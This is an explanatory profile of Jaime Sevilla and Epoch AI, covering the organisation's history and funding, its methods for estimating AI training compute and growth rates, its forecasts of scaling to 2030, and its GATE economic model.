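# Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI: research record, forecasts and statements on AI risk

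## How Sevilla came to found Epoch AI and what it set out to do

Jaime Sevilla (born 1996) is a Spanish researcher who studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and where it may go next. In 2022 he co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, which he has led since. Epoch collects data on AI models, their capabilities, and the chips and data centres they depend on, and its researchers use the data to forecast how AI will develop. Most of this research has several authors. Sevilla gives his own views mainly in interviews, forum posts and some essays.

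### From a spreadsheet to an organisation

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and in 2019 finished a five-year double degree in mathematics and computer engineering at the Complutense University of Madrid. The next year he began a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen. According to his *cv*, he studied how to explain the workings of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different things depend on one another. He was already interested in prediction. *Jaime Sevilla*, his affiliate page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), mentions earlier work on forecast aggregation, which means merging several forecasts into one.

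Covid restrictions then kept Sevilla indoors in Scotland, with time to think about where AI was heading. He was surprised to find nobody analysing the field's trends systematically, Henshall (2024) recounts in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* for Time magazine. Sevilla later singled out one precedent, a 2018 OpenAI post on the growth of computing power in AI. He set to work with Pablo Villalobos, who had first come across him as a high school student. Sevilla, then in his first year at university, had returned to his old high school to talk about rationality and AI, and Villalobos was in the audience.

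The two read old machine-learning papers in their spare time and copied figures into a spreadsheet. At first they recorded each system's parameter count, the number of values in a model that training adjusts. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sevilla conceded that this was "hardly the most important metric" but noted that it was easy to estimate. The spreadsheet had just over a hundred entries, chosen by loose criteria. A system qualified if it had more than 1,000 citations, improved on the previous best result by more than 10%, or was historically important in the compilers' judgment. Sevilla asked volunteers for an hour a week.

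In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published a first dataset of 139 systems in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. They offered $5 for every mistake found or system added, up to a total of $600. They acknowledged that the collection leaned towards academic work, papers in English, systems with figures that were easy to find, and systems they found interesting. They also thanked the Spanish effective altruism community for giving such projects a place to start. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. On 1 July Sevilla asked on the movement's forum for helpers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and fill in the spreadsheet.

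The people who answered his calls became the first Epoch team. Sevilla paused his PhD, and in early 2022 the group published a paper on the computing power used to train more than a hundred AI models, which went viral in parts of the internet. At a retreat that April, the members decided to form an organisation and picked its name with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI announced seven founders: Sevilla as director, Tamay Besiroglu as associate director, and Villalobos, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho.

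Open Philanthropy soon funded Epoch. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $1.96 million that June, which the foundation filed under potential risks from advanced AI. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and managed money for Epoch, which was not yet a charity itself. The founders planned to hire two to four people that summer, on salaries of $60,000 to $80,000.

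By June 2024 Epoch had 13 employees. In its annual impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) counted 21 full-time staff, $10.3 million raised and $5 million spent. Early that year it had left its sponsor and become an independent charity, with a board made up of Sevilla, Ajeya Cotra, Maria de la Lama and Tom Davidson. Davidson had advised the founders in 2022 while at Open Philanthropy. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, remains by far Epoch's largest donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the foundation in October 2026, nearly as much as the $25.1 million it had given in all previous years.

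Sevilla's title changed in 2026. Epoch called him its director in the January impact report, but his Epoch AI staff page, *Jaime Sevilla*, which includes work up to May 2026, lists him as co-founder and chief executive officer.

### Why computing power serves as the yardstick

Training compute soon replaced parameter counts, and Epoch uses it throughout its work. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters so that it makes fewer errors on a body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of that arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It does not include inference compute, the computing power needed to run the model after training.

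Companies seldom publish the total compute used to train a model, so Epoch's researchers look for which chips were used, how many, and for how long, and multiply. For example, if a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the training compute is 10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶), or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In *37*, an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) asked Sevilla in several ways why operations are worth counting. Sevilla answered that a model's scale is one of the best predictors of its performance, and that training compute is the best way to express scale. Parameter counts can mislead. A reader of the 2021 LessWrong post had pointed out that Google's Switch model had over a trillion parameters but used only a small fraction of them on any given input, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 used nearly all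 of its 175 billion. Counting operations makes the two models comparable, because only the parameters used on an input add to the total.

In the 2024 interview, Sevilla said training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which means it doubles every six months and grows tenfold every 20 months.

Training compute does not capture algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Sevilla estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold each year. He gave the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train; five years later the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent for about $700. Two models trained several years apart with the same compute can therefore differ considerably in performance. Filan also raised the concern that compute would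 become a poorer guide to performance once developers ran short of human-written text to train on. Sevilla left the question open but guessed that developers would find a way around the shortage, for instance by training on model-generated text.

Governments have their own reason to care about compute, because a regulator can count it and deny people access to it, which is much harder to do with an idea. President Biden's executive order on AI placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a compute threshold. Sevilla told Filan he had a "big suspicion" that the American drafters had looked at Epoch's data, but did not know how they chose the figure. Heim, by then at the RAND Corporation, told Henshall that the database had been invaluable to policymakers writing such rules. Heim co-founded Epoch and was still affiliated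 with it, so his account is informed but not independent.

### From the date of transformative AI to public understanding

The founders had a narrower purpose in 2022 than Epoch has now. They wanted to clarify "when and how" developers would build transformative AI, which they defined as AI that could affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. Their work was meant for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers who were deciding on a strategy for AI. They planned to gather data on the past two decades of machine learning and extrapolate the trends. They also planned to build quantitative models, with tools from economics and statistics, that would turn such trends into predictions and help them identify which trends most needed study.

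Sevilla's favourite comparison for this programme was with climate economics. William Nordhaus won a Nobel prize for joining models of the economy to models of the climate, to estimate how a given path of growth would affect temperatures and what the warming would cost. "He set the basis for rigorous study and thoughtful action guided by evidence," Sevilla told Henshall, and Epoch wanted to do the same for AI. Economists call Nordhaus's type of model an integrated assessment model, and in 2025 Epoch released one for AI automation, named GATE. Nordhaus could take the link between emissions and warming from physics, but nobody has an equally firm law connecting training compute to what AI will do in the economy. Sevilla told Filan that it was still a "huge open question" to him what a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP would be able to do.

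By June 2025 the mission had widened. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), which Sevilla signed as director, gives the aim as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. The audience now includes journalists and AI developers, and the mission is not centred on a single future event. Sevilla reasons that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average, including some he will disagree with. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* now describes the founding purpose in similar terms, as helping people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", although the 2022 announcement was about the timing of transformative AI and did not mention neutrality.

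The work itself had spread too. In the post Sevilla describes four kinds:

- **Data.** Epoch tracks AI models, hardware and supercomputers from open sources and publishes short analyses of the trends.
- **Benchmarks.** It writes tests of advanced abilities, the best known being FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.
- **Evaluations.** It runs publicly available models on such tests and posts the scores. In 2025 Sevilla was also considering tests of models before their release, but feared that confidentiality agreements would stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.
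- **Consulting and commissioned research.** Clients have included Google, the British government's science and technology department and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American energy nonprofit for which Epoch studied how much electricity AI needs.

Before taking on a client, Epoch's staff ask whether the project will deepen their understanding of AI, whether the client makes important decisions about the technology, whether they can publish the work, whether they can learn from the client, and whether the client will pay at least what industry consultants charge, so that a charity does not subsidise a company. Most of these are preferences, and Epoch can make exceptions, for example when a government wants advice on something sensitive. By late 2026 Epoch also asked whether it would have full editorial independence over anything it could publish.

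Paid work supports Epoch AI's public data in two ways. Some client projects produce the data directly. When Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, commissioned a study of AI models for biological sequences, Epoch gave it a short private report and released the underlying data publicly. Profit from other projects goes into the general budget, where Sevilla says it mainly pays for public data and independent reports. Epoch names its main clients but does not say how much most of them paid, so the total is hard to estimate. It raised $10.3 million from donors and clients in 2025, and the grants and donations it dates to that year add up to almost $10 million. Clients therefore provided only a small part of its funding, unless the two figures follow different accounting rules, which is possible with a grant that covers several years.

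In January 2026 Epoch AI set out plans to expand its data programmes, build more benchmarks, run more evaluations and continue doing research for partners that year, with most attention on the leading AI developers. It was looking for $3 million and could have used another $10 million. The October grant from Coefficient Giving far exceeds these amounts. *The Epoch Brief* for November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives an idea of the present range of work. It reports on where the world's AI chips have ended up, how biologists use language models, and a controlled test in which a freely downloadable model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

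### Measurements, forecasts and opinions

With so much under one name, it helps to ask of any statement from Sevilla or Epoch what could prove it wrong.

A measurement gives better information about something that has already happened. For example, Epoch estimated the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, which Google had not disclosed. The researchers made one estimate from the number of chips they thought Google had used and the likely length of the training run, and another from how much compute other models had needed to get similar test scores. The two roughly agreed, at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Sevilla told Filan that the result could still be off by a factor of five. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is about 14 months of growth. An error that large matters a great deal for a claim about one model but much less for a trend across hundreds of models and many years, provided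 the errors are not all in the same direction.

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies an outcome and a date, and only after the events have played out. One Epoch model gave even odds of transformative AI by 2033. Because it gave the same odds to a later date, reaching 2033 without transformative AI would not by itself refute the model. A fairer test is whether its assumptions, such as the growth of compute, hold up in the meantime. A model's output can also differ from what its makers believe. When Henshall reported the 2033 figure, Sevilla stressed that his colleagues' personal predictions ranged from a decade to a century away.

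Opinions about what people ought to do, such as whether AI development should go faster or slower, can't be tested against outcomes. Readers can check the facts they rely on and weigh the reasons, but people who accept every number in Epoch's database may still disagree. Epoch takes no position on AI policy as an organisation and encourages its staff to give their own. It publishes much of this commentary in a newsletter, Gradient Updates, under the names of individual authors. The newsletter also carries new estimates, so publication there is only a rough sign that a piece is opinion. In May 2026, for example, it published an estimate by Luke Emberson and Sevilla of how fast demand for inference compute is outgrowing supply.

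## How Sevilla and colleagues measured the growth of AI computing power

Epoch's best-known measurement, the growth rate of training compute, began with a paper that Sevilla's volunteers published in February 2022. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2022. They concluded that training compute had doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. They also thought a separate group of very large models had appeared in late 2015, with compute that doubled every ten months.

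### Choosing systems and estimating their compute

To be listed, a system had to learn from data, have experimental results and improve on earlier methods. It also had to be notable, by much the same criteria as in the original spreadsheet, though deployment in a notable setting now counted too. These criteria are hard to apply to new work, so the team used its own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards.

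Few papers state how much compute was used to train their models. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it, one of which is to count operations. When a language model reads a token (a word or part of a word), each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six per parameter per token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

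The other way is to multiply the speed of the chips by the training time. Its weak point is utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generated images. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days of training on Nvidia's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch assumes the chips managed 30% of that, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 50%, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. In the 2022 guide, the team suggested 30% for large language models and 40% for all other models, but was unsure of both figures.

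When the team used both methods on the same papers, the results agreed to within about a factor of two. To allow for errors of that size, they fitted each trend 1,000 times to resampled data and multiplied every estimate by a random number between a half and two. They counted only the final training run. Developers often train a system several times to choose its settings, but many papers don't report those runs.

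For each trend, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. A doubling time of T months means that compute grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, without the large-scale group | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
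| September 2015–2022, large-scale group | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the growth rate for 1952–2010 from 19 systems. They give the doubling time as 20 months in their summary and 18 in their conclusion, which correspond to growth of about 1.5 and 1.6 times a year. Both roughly match Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The change in growth rate around 2010 is much larger than these uncertainties, and it hardly depends on whether the new period starts in 2010 or 2012.

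### Whether the large-scale era was a real break

Four years earlier, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI had calculated a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year, from 15 systems between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, compute grows about 200,000-fold in five years, compared with about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

The two datasets are consistent. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted theirs to the years from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaZero, a game-playing system from the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. So OpenAI had correctly measured a period of fast growth, but that period ended. The researcher Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At OpenAI's rate, GPT-3 would have taken several hundred times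 as much.

One explanation is that a single trend slowed down. Sevilla's team preferred the explanation that rich companies began a second line of much larger models in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo, while ordinary models kept growing as before. If they are right, OpenAI got such a high figure because it mixed the two lines and counted the jump between them as growth.

The evidence for a second trend line, for large models, was weak, and Sevilla and colleagues were open about this. They first marked the large models by eye on the chart, then looked for a statistical cut-off that would reproduce their choice. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average compute, on a logarithmic scale, of systems from around the same time. This put 20 systems in the group, but they named 13 that could reasonably go on either side. Lowering the cut-off enlarged the group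 to 32 systems and only changed its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slope is therefore fairly robust, but that doesn't establish that the large models are a distinct group, because a cut-off can separate the highest-compute models from the rest in any collection.

Spending is better evidence of a break in the trend. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and that of AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played StarCraft, at $12 million, both far above the earlier trend in spending. But both were unusual projects, and two years after the paper Sevilla stopped treating large-scale models as a separate category.

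### From three eras to fivefold growth

In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán updated the analysis for Epoch AI in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. They had 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. They also simplified the definition of a frontier model to one that ranked among the top ten in training compute when it was released.

On the same data, the old cut-off would have given growth of 3.7 times a year for the largest models since 2010, while the new top-ten rule gave 5.3. Growth at the frontier did slow, but in every version of the fit the most likely break was in 2018 instead of late 2015. After the break, compute grew 4.2 times a year, or 3.3 times if the two largest AlphaGo systems are included. Sevilla and Roldán excluded these systems because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. The "large-scale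 era" was therefore probably a product of the old cut-off and a few game-playing systems that used unusually large amounts of compute.

Other subsets of the data gave similar rates. The computing power used to train notable models of all sizes grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Language models started far behind, and their computing power grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from mid-2017 until the largest of them caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. Their growth then slowed to a factor of five a year. Sevilla and Roldán recommended "4-5x" a year as a summary.

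Sevilla and colleagues also checked their growth rates against GPT-4. Starting from GPT-3's release in May 2020, fourfold growth a year leads to about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and fivefold growth leads to 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is between the two, at 2 × 10²⁵. However, the data used to calculate the growth rates already included GPT-4, which weakens the test. With data only up to mid-2020, the same methods give growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the frontier. A forecast made then for March 2023 would have ranged from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which includes Epoch's estimate but is not very precise.

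As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* that the computing power used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Fivefold annual growth is a doubling every 5.2 months.

### Where the growth comes from

In his interview with Filan, Sevilla split the growth into parts. Training chips had been delivering about 35% more computation per dollar each year. Growth factors multiply, so fourfold annual growth leaves 4 ÷ 1.35, or almost threefold a year, for everything else. Developers had lengthened their typical training runs from one month to about three over seven years, and had switched to less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Most of the rest came from companies' willingness to spend far more each year.

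Epoch AI later fitted a separate trend to each component of this growth for the largest models since 2018. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third, so duration mattered more than Sevilla had suggested.

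Training runs cannot keep getting longer, however. Sevilla pointed out to Filan that a developer who waits gets better methods and better chips, so a ten-year run would be outperformed by one started in its final year. Suppose a developer spends a fixed amount each month and must keep the chips and methods it began with. If a dollar of training becomes about four times as effective every year, a run that must end on a given date achieves the most if it lasts 1/ln 4 of a year, or between eight and nine months. That fits the view in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

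Chip supply sets another limit. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is half the growth rate of frontier training compute. A developer can outpace chip sales only temporarily, by taking a larger share of them.

The fourfold yearly improvement in that calculation comes mostly from algorithmic progress. Sevilla's figure of about threefold a year is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch. Ideally one would train models to the same performance with the methods of different years and compare the compute, but hardly anyone has run that experiment. The researchers instead collected published results and fitted equations that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size, its training data and its year. They started from a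 standard scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that no amount of scale removes. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The researchers treated better methods as multipliers that make N and D effectively larger each year. They tried 14 versions of the equation and chose one that matched their understanding of how scale and performance relate. It implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. In yearly terms the range is wide, from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

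Sevilla told Filan that the "bane of my existence" was the assumption that an improvement helps equally at every scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may beat older designs only once a model is large enough. If so, one number cannot describe the benefit for both small and large developers. Progress in methods is also hard to separate from growth in compute, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Sevilla believed this dependence was strong, based on informal conversations with people at the laboratories.

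### GPT-5 and the rising demand for inference

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this by how developers divide compute between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further for particular uses, such as following instructions or reasoning through a problem. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

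Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more valuable. Epoch's analysts estimate, from limited data, that these techniques reduced the pre-training needed to reach a given level of performance by about a factor of ten. In their illustration, a developer who once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time, data and experiments, while Anthropic's models were ahead of its own at coding. Epoch's analysts expected the dip in compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

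Meanwhile, OpenAI's total use of compute was rising. Its spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, and Epoch's trend excludes those experiments. It is also unclear what counts as part of a training run. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, the large model's compute arguably belongs in the small one's total.

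GPT-5 was also part of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold yearly growth over that period would have meant more than 50 times as much. The trend was accurate for the models that used the most compute, but those were often not the most capable ones, so Epoch's definition of the frontier no longer fully matched what most people mean by it.

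Since spending drives most of the growth, it also matters whether models earn back what they cost. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) examined GPT-5's finances in *Can AI companies become profitable?*. OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue after computing costs, compared with 60–80% at a typical software company, according to a passage that the user nl quoted on the forum Hacker News. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*, a summary of the analysis, adds that GPT-5's four months as the leading model were too short to recover its research and development costs. These figures are uncertain. In March 2026, Sevilla and his coauthors raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs after hearing from people familiar with the matter.

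Running models has become a large use of compute. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Sevilla asked how many tokens per second the world's chips could produce. They imagined all of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of total supply, running one large Chinese model, Kimi K2.6. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a chip can process a request, but generating the answer is limited by memory speed, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters and the stored conversation. Emberson and Sevilla calculated how long the arithmetic and the memory fetches would each take for a batch of requests, used the longer time, and corrected the result against 111 real test runs.

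They estimated a capacity of about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000, which are common when AI agents write software. They estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processes and one estimate of the worldwide total had both been growing about tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply was almost tripling each year.

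The supply estimate in this comparison is much more reliable than the demand estimate. Token counts combine small and large models, and prices fell while the counts rose, so part of the increase may reflect cheaper tokens and smaller models. Supply has also begun to grow faster for some uses. Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026 that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, though that is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

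### Measuring what companies do not disclose

Most leading developers now keep the details of their training runs secret. Sevilla told Filan that he was "a bit sad" about this, though he understood that the numbers help competitors. He gave Gemini Ultra as an example of a model whose training compute could still be estimated; estimates from hardware and from test scores had roughly agreed. For the test-score estimate, Epoch took each test on which Google had published a score, plotted earlier models' scores against their known compute, and read off how much compute a score like Gemini Ultra's would normally require.

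That method assumes that a new model uses its compute as efficiently as older models did. If algorithmic progress triples efficiency each year and Gemini Ultra's methods were a year ahead, the estimate would be three times its actual compute. Such estimates also can't be evidence that compute predicts performance, because the method already assumes that it does.

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database, which now covers more than 3,500 models, by reliability. It considers "confident" estimates accurate within a factor of three, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Even if the errors all ran in one direction, growth could still be very fast. If Epoch had the 2020 models right but overestimated every recent one fivefold, growth over six years would be 3.8 times a year instead of five.

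Missing models are a more serious problem. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, the record should have reached about 3 × 10²⁷. Either no developer had trained such a model, or none had revealed enough for Epoch to count it, or the list was out of date. The database also dates models by their public release, so it lags behind what companies have built. Sevilla guessed in 2024 that the models companies were testing internally might be two to four times larger.

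Epoch has responded by measuring things that are harder to hide. It tracks the construction of data centres through satellite images and building permits, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers. These measurements give an upper limit on the size of a training run but not its actual size, because a company can divide the same chips differently between training, experiments and customers.

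### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators who set a compute threshold have to decide how to keep it up to date. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and lets the European Commission change that threshold. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had exceeded the threshold before the Act became law. It has also projected how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds up to 2030, but cautions that the full number of published models could be four times higher for thresholds far below the frontier.

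When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order, which had set the higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the federal reporting requirement lapsed. Later that year, California used the same threshold in its frontier AI law, SB 53, which also counts compute used to modify a model after its initial training. Much of GPT-5's improvement over its predecessors came from this later training, which a count of pre-training compute alone would miss.

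Algorithmic progress also makes a fixed compute threshold less effective. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later with about 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold.

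## What Sevilla has forecast and how the forecasts compare with events

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024), Sevilla and colleagues examined whether developers could find enough electricity, chips and data to keep training compute growing at its past rate of fourfold a year until the end of the decade. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.

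### Power, chips, data and latency

The team estimated how large a run each constraint would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of data centres | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
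| Data | Equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Power is the tightest limit. The team started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts of power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. But they expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long, spreading the energy use over more time. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. They thought the best-supplied American company could provide about 8 gigawatts for one run.

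For data, Sevilla worked through an example with Filan. The public web holds about 400 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 20 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers would therefore need images, video or model-generated text to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They would need only about twice as much data, because model size grows in proportion to the data and compute therefore grows with the square of the amount of data.

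The latency limit exists because each step of training can start only after the previous one finishes. Developers can reduce the number of steps by processing more tokens in each, but beyond a certain batch size the extra tokens add little. This limit is well above the others.

The ranges for power, chips and data all start below 2 × 10²⁹, so "probably feasible" is a judgement about the middle of each range. The team also set aside the question of whether companies would want to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

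### Spreading a run over many sites

Epoch AI returned to the question of power in October 2025, when utilities were struggling to offer even 5 gigawatts in one place. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* therefore describes a 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre would connect the sites.

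Every site would hold a copy of the model and process part of each batch of data. The sites would then pool their adjustments to the model before starting the next batch. Epoch's researchers considered a model with 72 trillion parameters and a training run of 100 days, which left about five seconds per batch. They allowed a quarter of a second for the exchange, so that it would lengthen the run by at most 5%. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network. Sending the adjustments takes another 190 milliseconds if each link carries six petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for building the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

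The harder problems are practical, such as getting permits in many states and keeping a more complicated system running. The researchers expected companies to prefer large single campuses and to split a training run across sites only when they could not get enough power in one place. They concluded that power was unlikely to slow AI scaling much.

The design also gives a rough check on the 2024 study. With 2025 chips, 10 gigawatts for 100 days yields 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the 2030 figure. If chips become 28% more energy-efficient each year, as the 2024 team assumed, the same power would yield about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The two studies are therefore roughly consistent, but a developer would need far more than 6 gigawatts to finish in 100 days.

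Some smaller companies train models over the internet, on computers with many different owners. To save bandwidth, each computer can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing the results. With this method, a network of 10,000 computers might need six times as many operations to reach the same performance. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the compute in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but the largest still used a thousandth as much as frontier models. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly GPT-4's total. Epoch concluded that internet training probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. It could still produce fairly large models that escape any regulation that relies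 on finding big data centres.

### GATE and the willingness to invest

Whether anyone will pay for such runs depends on how much revenue AI generates. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues published *GATE* in March 2025. It presents the model of AI and the economy that Sevilla had described to Filan as a work in progress. Ege Erdil started the project and developed many of its main ideas, and Sevilla worked on the code and the writing.

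GATE begins with spending on chips, on research into better hardware and on research into better algorithms. All three increase "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. Developers can use it to train larger models, which can do more kinds of tasks, or to run more copies of a model, which can do more of each task. As AI takes on more of the economy's work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. This loop slows because expanding chip production quickly is disproportionately expensive and because the tasks that only people can do limit how much output can grow.

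Users choose the assumptions, including how much training compute would automate all work and how gradually automation proceeds before then. For each year, GATE calculates world output, consumption, the largest training run, the share of tasks AI does, and how developers divide compute between training and running AI. Users cannot learn from GATE how much compute full automation needs, because that is one of the inputs. GATE also leaves out data shortages, which makes automation look too fast, and AI's effect on research outside AI, which makes growth look too slow.

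In GATE, a single imaginary planner decides how much the whole economy invests, with the aim of maximising people's consumption over time. The model doesn't include competing companies or nervous investors. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will require. An optional setting instead gives the planner several possible amounts, each with a probability. This uncertainty makes the planner more cautious at first. If three possibilities start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and events rule out the last, the other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%.

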